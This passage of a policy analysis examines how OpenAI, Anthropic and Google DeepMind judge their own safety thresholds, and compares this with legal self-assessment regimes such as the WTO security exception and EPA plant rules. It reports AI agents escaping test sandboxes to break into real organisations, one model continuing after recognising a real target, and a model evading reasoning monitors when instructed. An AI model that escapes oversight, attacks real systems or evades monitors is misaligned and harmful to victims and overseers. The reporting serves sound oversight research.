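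The other route to Critical fits the July events better, because it requires only that a model devise and execute a new attack strategy from a general goal. The agents' goal was to succeed in a test, and they worked out for themselves whom to attack. It remains open whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was new. OpenAI had itself called the incident "unprecedented" and concluded that advanced models could exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems".

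In August OpenAI stated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and in September it called a different model the first it had designated Critical, so it had not given the prototype that designation. OpenAI gave no reason for this in either statement. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses internally, but it covers a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts a severe risk. A research prototype that the company never meant to release may not have had a formal assessment. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so outsiders cannot easily test it now.

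### A partial pause for Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had reached this conclusion the night before. It would test Astra in isolated environments, encrypt the model, monitor its use and involve government agencies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

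The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development", but the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. One defence is that OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. That is hard to reconcile with its decision in February, when the same doubt was enough for it to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

A better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the company announced new controls in the same statement. The wording supports this, since it does not require OpenAI to finish installing the safeguards before work resumes. But the framework contained no Critical standard, so OpenAI was writing one for a model it already had and wanted to release. On this reading, the halt could end as soon as the company wrote down a standard it found acceptable.

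OpenAI did stop some valuable work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to deploy. The largest planned training run remained on hold, along with many tests and training tasks involving Astra. New monitoring software would inspect models' reasoning and actions, and staff who could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

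Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in September it said the two-week pause followed the incident. Without the attack, the Astra assessment might have led to a much smaller pause.

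In the August announcement, OpenAI also said it planned to revise the framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the rewrite was already under way. In April 2025, the company had expected to make its next update before a model became Critical. SB 53 allows OpenAI to change its thresholds at any time, including after a model has reached one, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

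### Astra's designation and release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also gained full administrator rights on a well-defended operating system. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation.

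Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. These scores reflect the fuller access that OpenAI planned for defenders, not the version for ordinary users, so they are evidence of what the model can do but not of how well its safeguards work.

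In the same document, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also based tests on the July incident, giving models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, and a model may behave differently in a situation its developer did not anticipate.

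OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical. It initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The framework allows OpenAI to release even a Critical model if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

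One of those safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that Astra was better aligned overall and that it had seen the model evade monitors mostly when instructed to. The company was therefore relying more on the model's good behaviour and less on its own ability to catch bad behaviour.

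### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The caption cites California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. It does not cite SB 53, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids. An SB 53 violation could still form part of the case because the unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

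The older laws offer the state some advantages. SB 53 provides only for penalties, while a nuisance claim can lead to an order requiring OpenAI to remove the danger. Under the older laws, the attorney general also does not have to win an argument about what the framework meant. SB 53's duty to report safety incidents also fits the attack poorly, because most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but not if the deception occurred in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

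The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped their environment. In July, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but the complaint alleges that the company now claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The most serious new allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's examples include attacks on foreign government databases holding health information and an incident in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. On 28 July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" of models using exposed credentials, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. The two accounts may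 be compatible, because the incidents could range from trivial to grave and OpenAI's review was still under way in July, but outsiders cannot tell without a list of the incidents.

The state and OpenAI disagree about whether the company has been open. According to the complaint, OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. Anthropic's disclosure of similar break-ins gives his objection some basis but does not answer the allegation about the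 subpoenas.

SB 53 did not give the attorney general the records either. The quarterly reports under the law are summaries that the company writes and sends to the Office of Emergency Services. If the lawsuit survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can ask the court to order the company to produce its records of the other incidents.

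## Anthropic's decisions about its own safety thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has let an outside evaluator read confidential evidence behind its safety judgments, but Anthropic decides how much of that evidence the evaluator may publish. Its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, and other leading AI companies later introduced their own.

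### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had reached a threshold. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that can elect most of the directors.

In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, according to the company's change log. It must also approve the reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the board and the Trust must both give their approval if Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is low, meaning that its model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose.

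The trustees do not have to use these powers. When Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review and advised it to request one next time. Employees can report suspected violations of the policy and, under a 2026 revision of the reporting rules, can also ask informally whether something might be a violation.

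### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections it called AI Safety Level 3, which no earlier Claude model had carried. Its testers thought the model might be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and its policy did not require it to decide. The policy required stricter safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold, or that the company had not established was sufficiently far below one. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, kept the baseline safeguards.

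Level 3 requires protection against misuse and against theft of the model by sophisticated criminals. In October 2024 Anthropic described its plans to prevent misuse: checks on who gets special access, real-time filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

The precaution was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for an unprepared company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began work on the safeguards while its newest model did not need them. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also made the standard slightly easier to meet by amending a footnote so that the protection against theft no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The old footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. An essay from the day of the release, *Anthropic is quietly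 backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises.

Anthropic's caution about the threshold did not guarantee that its safeguards worked. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the company disclosed a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

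### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. A model with that ability might speed up the development of more capable models so much that nobody could manage the risks. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the dangers from a model that pursues its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

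In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The model scored so close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's automated tests of independent work that they could no longer show how far below the threshold it was. The company admitted that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the judgment rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 1%.

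Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR had other objections to the survey. Employees could tell from its title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on them. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up,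 but the tools had slowed them down.

The survey question was also the wrong one for the danger Anthropic had in mind. If AI did all the programming and ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction, progress could accelerate enormously without any model fully replacing a researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a risky field of science. The evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it supports METR's conclusion but not the decision to release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic veto the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

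In 2025 Anthropic had treated doubt as a reason for stricter safeguards, and the test in its policy was still whether a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. A survey whose lowest answer covered everything up to 50% could not show that a model was. The two decisions differed less than this suggests, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR (2026) reviewed that report too, and read five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

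### An acceleration of 1.97

Anthropic's policy now ties its research threshold to the speed of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it by making, or expecting to make, two years of normal progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speed-up and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

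Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of one of its assessments. The weaknesses it lists include the possibility that models notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. On the research threshold, the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version placed its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to its threshold.

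METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since data on how to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that the threshold addresses, but the company also had an interest in what readers concluded. METR was at least able to publish a table of what it was not allowed to discuss.

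Anthropic changed its answer within three months and told investors first. On 2 November, when it was about to sell shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also warned there that it might rewrite the policy, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news digest. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had concluded in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the safety report covers a single model, while the amended prospectus covers the company's overall progress and future models.

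Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Misleading investors can be very expensive under securities law, which may explain why such an important safety judgment appeared in a share prospectus. Basing the decision on expectations was cautious, since faster progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

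Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop anything. The policy describes plans for when it is met, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Seven versions in fifteen months

Anthropic has changed the policy often. Anthropic lists seven new versions between March 2025 and July 2026. The table covers the first six.

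| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two | More precise |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the Level 3 security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and introduced regular risk reports | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
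| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the research threshold as doubled progress, not doubled productivity of researchers | Probably harder to reach |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Trust its role in external reviews | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Version 3.0 made the biggest change. The 2025 policy required set safeguards once a model came too close to a threshold. The current policy recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole than Anthropic promises to take alone, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. GovAI points out that the new risk reports let the company declare the industry's overall risk unacceptable while it continues its own work.

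Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for continuing to develop advanced AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also argues that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt better practices, because job candidates and customers reward it for being responsible.

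Critics reply that Anthropic is itself driving the race. The day before its share sale in November, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a public statement about the risks it was taking, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisation that led the statement. Conditional promises are also a problem because, if every developer reserves the right to proceed on the grounds that its competitors are proceeding, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

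A company is also less likely to breach a rule that it can rewrite. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months. A company that misses a statutory deadline can face a penalty and cannot change the deadline. Under SB 53, Anthropic must publish a justification when it materially changes its policy, but it does not need anyone's agreement.

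Anthropic had a sensible reason, however. Rushed tests tend to understate what a model can do, because testers have less time to draw out its abilities. The same review found that the original policy called for a safety margin nobody knew how to measure, since the company could not confidently predict how a model would improve with more computing power. Tests that were informative in 2024 were saturated by 2026. A law that had fixed those tests in 2023 would have made the company keep running them after they stopped distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones.

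The timing of a revision therefore deserves as much attention as its content. A change made long before any model comes near a threshold is easier to trust than one made eight days before a release. Anthropic defined the research threshold in April 2026, when it was already struggling to rule the threshold out. The definition required progress to double, not just researchers' productivity. This gave the company more room, because progress also depends on computing power and would probably not double if productivity did. Anthropic still announced in November that it had met the threshold under that definition.

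### Google DeepMind and the meaning of "release"

A company can also postpone a duty by choosing how to interpret its terms. In March 2025 Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" version, without a safety report. Google said the report was due once the model became generally available, and it published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about safety testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Early releases help developers find faults, but this one also exposed the public to the risks that a safety report should cover before Google had published one.

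### Three break-ins among 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

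The tests asked a model to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security laboratory that supplied the test environments.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time it recognised that the system was real, and it did not stop for that reason.
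- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, one of them at a security company whose credentials Claude then used to go further. Its written reasoning had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

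Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The open connection was an operational failure, and the models had been told to attack. But this explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic itself accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour in how far it went.

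The company could count these incidents because it had a complete list of its test runs. The FDA has no such list for food ingredients. The earliest break-in dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected it. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR that would include every transcript. The count covers only escapes to the internet during hacking tests, so it does not show how often other kinds of failure occur.

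The policy's thresholds were of little use here. The August risk report did not treat hacking as one of its core threats. thezvi found this odd but understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. Anthropic had also run the tests without the filters it uses on released models, and it says those filters would have blocked the attacks.

### A delay that no regulator ordered

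On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

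Forecasters have estimated how much time such measures gain. Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

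| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated | 126 days until superintelligence |

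The training delay gains so little time because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks his figure of two to three days is slightly too low, and all his estimates are highly uncertain. The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland also favours a much longer pause and an international agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

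Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was considering the harm to Anthropic, while the forecasters were estimating the benefit to everyone else, so the delay may hurt the company significantly and still achieve little.

Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause development even when its rules do not require it. The company can also end such a pause at its own discretion, and in January it will decide for itself whether its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who may be able to see whether it has met its own standard. Amodei wants the law to require such access and to let the government block dangerous training and releases. Lifland expects that officials would also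 have to make disputed judgments, but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

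## How the cases compare and how a self-assessment can be challenged

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security is good enough to resume training. The parties in the other cases also make the first judgment themselves, but what can happen next varies widely. The table applies the five questions already asked of EU competition law.

| Case | Who decides? | By what test? | Whom must the party tell? | Who can challenge it? | What does a wrong answer cost? |
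|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British journalism exemption | The publisher | Reasonable belief | Nobody | People in the story, the ICO | Damages, or a fine if a court lets the ICO impose one |
| Swedish publishing certificate, until 2026 | The publisher, once certified | Holding the certificate | The media authority, when applying | People listed, mainly through defamation law | Almost nothing under data protection law |
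| Research under the GDPR | The organisation doing it | Objective, with a broad definition | Usually nobody | Regulators, and people who find out | An order, a fine or damages |
| Copying for research under EU copyright law | The research organisation | Objective | Nobody | Copyright owners | An order to stop, and damages |
| American food ingredients | The manufacturer | Objective | Nobody, unless the FDA's proposal takes effect | The FDA, or outsiders by petition | Seizure of the food |
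| AI Act, leaving the high-risk list | The provider | Objective | A database, most of it public | National authorities, on their own initiative or a complaint | An order to comply, then up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, research and testing | The developer | Objective, but its meaning is disputed | Nobody | The AI Office, for general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
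| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Thresholds that OpenAI wrote | The public, in a report on each new model | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Thresholds that Anthropic wrote | The public, in redacted reports | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only the exemption from the AI Act's high-risk list combines an objective test written by a legislature, a public record and a large possible fine, and its duties do not apply until December 2027.

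The same few failures recur across the cases. In Sweden, MrKoll could refuse to delete people's data simply because it held a certificate, regardless of its purpose. The Royal Free stretched the definition of direct care to include testing an app on 1.6 million patients' records. American food companies or their consultants chose the assessors in all 451 of the notices that Neltner and colleagues examined. OpenAI reinterpreted its own safeguard requirement after GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered it, and Anthropic rewrote a security standard eight days before it had to meet it. The FDA does not know how many ingredients companies have declared safe, because they are not required to notify it.

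### Reasons written at the time

A party that writes down and dates its reasons before it knows whether anyone will object commits itself to one account, which a reviewer can then check against the facts.

METR could identify the weakness of Anthropic's survey of 16 employees only because the company had kept the questions, the answers and a note of whom it contacted afterwards. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, there was no such record, and OpenAI explained what it had meant by its safeguard requirement only after a model had met the requirement's wording. A memorandum from April 2025 on the safeguard's purpose could have settled much of the argument, whichever side it favoured.

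It is hard to make sure that the record dates from the time of the decision. The ICO lets publishers write theirs afterwards, which is reasonable for a reporter on a deadline, but a judge must then work out whether the publisher held the stated belief when it made the decision. AI developers have much less need to write their reasons afterwards, since they spend weeks or months testing a model before release. Written reasons are not essential, though. Brian Woods of True Vision had no paperwork on data protection, but the tribunal accepted part of his case because he could explain what he had considered.

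### Reviewing a judgment for good faith

International trade law has a developed method for testing a party's reasons without replacing its judgment. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), one of the main treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall into a listed category, such as measures taken in wartime or another "emergency in international relations".

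Governments avoided litigating this exception for decades, until Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on its trade. From 2016 Russia required road and rail cargo travelling from Ukraine to Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan to enter Russia only through Belarus. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2020), explains that Russia claimed "sole discretion" over its security interests and argued that the panel hearing the case could therefore only note that Russia had invoked the exception. Russia did not defend the restrictions on their merits.

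The panel rejected this argument in April 2019 by separating the questions of fact from the questions of judgment. IELP Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces the main passages. The panel's review had two stages:

1. **Was there an emergency?** The panel decided this objectively. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found that one had existed between Russia and Ukraine since 2014, relying on evidence such as other countries' sanctions and a resolution of the UN General Assembly.
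2. **Did Russia consider the measures necessary for its security?** The panel left this to Russia, provided that Russia acted in good faith. A government must describe its security interests well enough to "demonstrate their veracity", and must not simply relabel trade interests as security. Its measures must also meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as protection for those interests.

At the second stage, the panel required a government to be more specific about the interests at stake the further the situation was from war. Russia's conflict with Ukraine was close to war, so Russia could win while saying little about its interests.

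The threshold is very low. According to the journal's note, Russia would have failed only if its measures were so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly see them as protecting its security. That test is more lenient than the reasonable belief test for British journalists. The United States, which had argued that judges could not review such claims at all, complained that the panel had made Russia's arguments for it. The criticism has some merit, because when a reviewer supplies the missing reasons, the next party has less incentive to write its own.

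A second case showed that a state can fail to meet even a low threshold. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in 2017 and invoked the equivalent exception in the WTO's treaty on intellectual property. Qatar complained that a Saudi operation called beoutQ was pirating the broadcasts of the Qatari company beIN. According to Slaw's *WTO National Security Exception* (2020), a column on a Canadian legal site, the panel accepted that a ban on contact with Qataris could plausibly include stopping Saudi lawyers from acting for beIN. It did not accept that the exception covered Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, because prosecutors could have acted without dealing with any Qatari. The panel found "no rational or logical connection" between that failure and the break in relations.

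The United States had told that panel, in USTR's *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2019), that the exception was "self-judging", but it later lost cases over its own measures. Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* (2023), by the law professor Tania Voon, describes rulings from late 2022 on American steel and aluminium duties and on a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". The panels decided that neither global excess steel capacity nor concern about human rights in Hong Kong amounted to an emergency. Because the claims failed at this objective stage, the panels did not have to question the government's sincerity.

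The rulings had little effect, because the United States appealed to a body that cannot hear appeals. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, whose last member left in 2020, and a panel report does not take effect while an appeal is pending. By 2023, WTO members had adopted only the Russian report. The United States used the same tactic in February 2026 against a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to South Centre's *The IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026).

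The panel's division of fact from judgment could also work for AI companies. A reviewer could decide objectively whether a model completed an attack in a test, because that is a question of fact. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable involves more judgment, so the reviewer could ask only for an honest and plausible explanation. On the sliding scale, a company whose reading departs from the plain words of its own policy would have to explain that reading in more detail. OpenAI's reading of its safeguard requirement would probably pass a plausibility test, since the neighbouring column of its table supports it. Catching an error of that kind would require a stricter standard.

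### Notice before use: the rule on gene-modified plants

A reviewer can test the reasons for a self-assessment only after learning that a party has made one. A US rule on genetically modified plants shows how a legislator or regulator can, without requiring prior approval, guarantee that reviewers find out.

American pesticide law covers the substances a plant makes to protect itself and the genetic material that produces them. A developer normally has to register such a product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. In 2023 the EPA exempted two groups of genetically engineered products that conventional breeding could also have produced. In one group, the developer uses genetic material found in a plant that the crop could breed with. In the other, called "loss-of-function", the developer weakens or disables one of the crop's own genes, such as one that a disease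 needs to infect it.

Section 174.90 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets developers of loss-of-function plants decide for themselves that they qualify for an exemption. Section 174.91, reproduced in eCFR's *Submitting a letter of self-determination*, sets out the procedure. Before doing anything that pesticide law would otherwise regulate, such as selling seed, the developer sends the EPA an electronic letter. The letter names the plant species, the type of trait and the provision relied on, and identifies the gene by its number in a public database. An official signs and dates a certification.

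The exemption "does not apply until EPA confirms receipt" of the developer's letter. The EPA's system sends the confirmation automatically, so the developer loses almost no time, and no official reviews the claim first. But a developer that sells without sending the letter is selling an unregistered pesticide, even if its claim to the exemption is sound. The FDA's proposal for food ingredients is weaker, because an unreported ingredient could still be lawful.

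The EPA can also reopen a self-determination. According to eCFR's *Determining eligibility*, if the agency learns that one was wrong, it will generally notify the developer in writing, ask for information and then give its conclusion. In urgent cases, it may take enforcement action without warning. The developer must report any alleged harm to people or the environment, which gives the EPA one source of information. It must also keep for five years the documents it would have submitted for official confirmation.

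The EPA's 2020 proposal would have let developers in both groups decide for themselves whether their plants qualified, according to the agency's explanation in the Federal Register (2023). Some commenters worried about incorrect claims, and in the final rule the EPA kept self-determination only for loss-of-function plants, because the criteria are straightforward and a developer is unlikely to misapply them by accident. For the other group, the EPA must confirm that the plant qualifies before the exemption applies. Seed companies and soybean growers objected that the rule would hamper innovation, according to Agri-Pulse's *Seed and soybean groups blast EPA rule on plant-incorporated protectants*.

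Even the simple category has a difficult boundary, because disabling a gene sometimes makes another gene more active. If the developer intends that second gene to produce the protective substance, the plant does not qualify. In July 2023 the EPA published examples to help developers tell which plants qualify (EPA, 2023).

The letter shows that someone has used the exemption but contains little evidence that the claim is correct. Two commenters wanted more information in the letter, including a short account of how the developer introduced the trait. The EPA refused because it would not review the letters, though it can demand the records later. The agency expected only one to ten eligible products a year, so its staff could feasibly check every one. By comparison, the FDA already receives about 60 notices a year for human food.

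An AI developer could send a similar letter before relying on a rule-out judgment, so that a regulator would know there was a judgment to examine. But by the EPA's own reasoning, the letter alone would not be enough for difficult AI judgments, which would need confirmation, as some plants do. Honest error is much more likely with these judgments than with a disabled plant gene, since Anthropic's employees gave conflicting answers about a threshold and OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

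### Registers and expiry dates

A public register extends notice to competitors, journalists and anyone affected. It also gives an auditor a list to sample at random, which the FDA lacks. The LAION dataset served as a kind of accidental register for Robert Kneschke, but only Anthropic could search the full list of its test runs.

A party with a weak claim may still avoid registering, but it gains less by doing so if the exemption depends on registration, as it does with the EPA's letter.

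Expiry dates force a party to make its judgment again, but this achieves little unless renewal involves a fresh look at the facts. The Swedish certificates, for example, last ten years, and the holder can renew one by meeting the same formal conditions.

The facts change quickly in AI, and Anthropic's answer on its research threshold changed within three months. A judgment about a model can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because users find better ways to draw out its abilities. Food ingredients change less, but knowledge about them grows, as it did with cyclamate sweeteners. These examples don't prove that a fixed expiry date works better than a duty to reconsider when new evidence appears, and none of the cases directly compares the two.

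### Assessors whom the party does not choose

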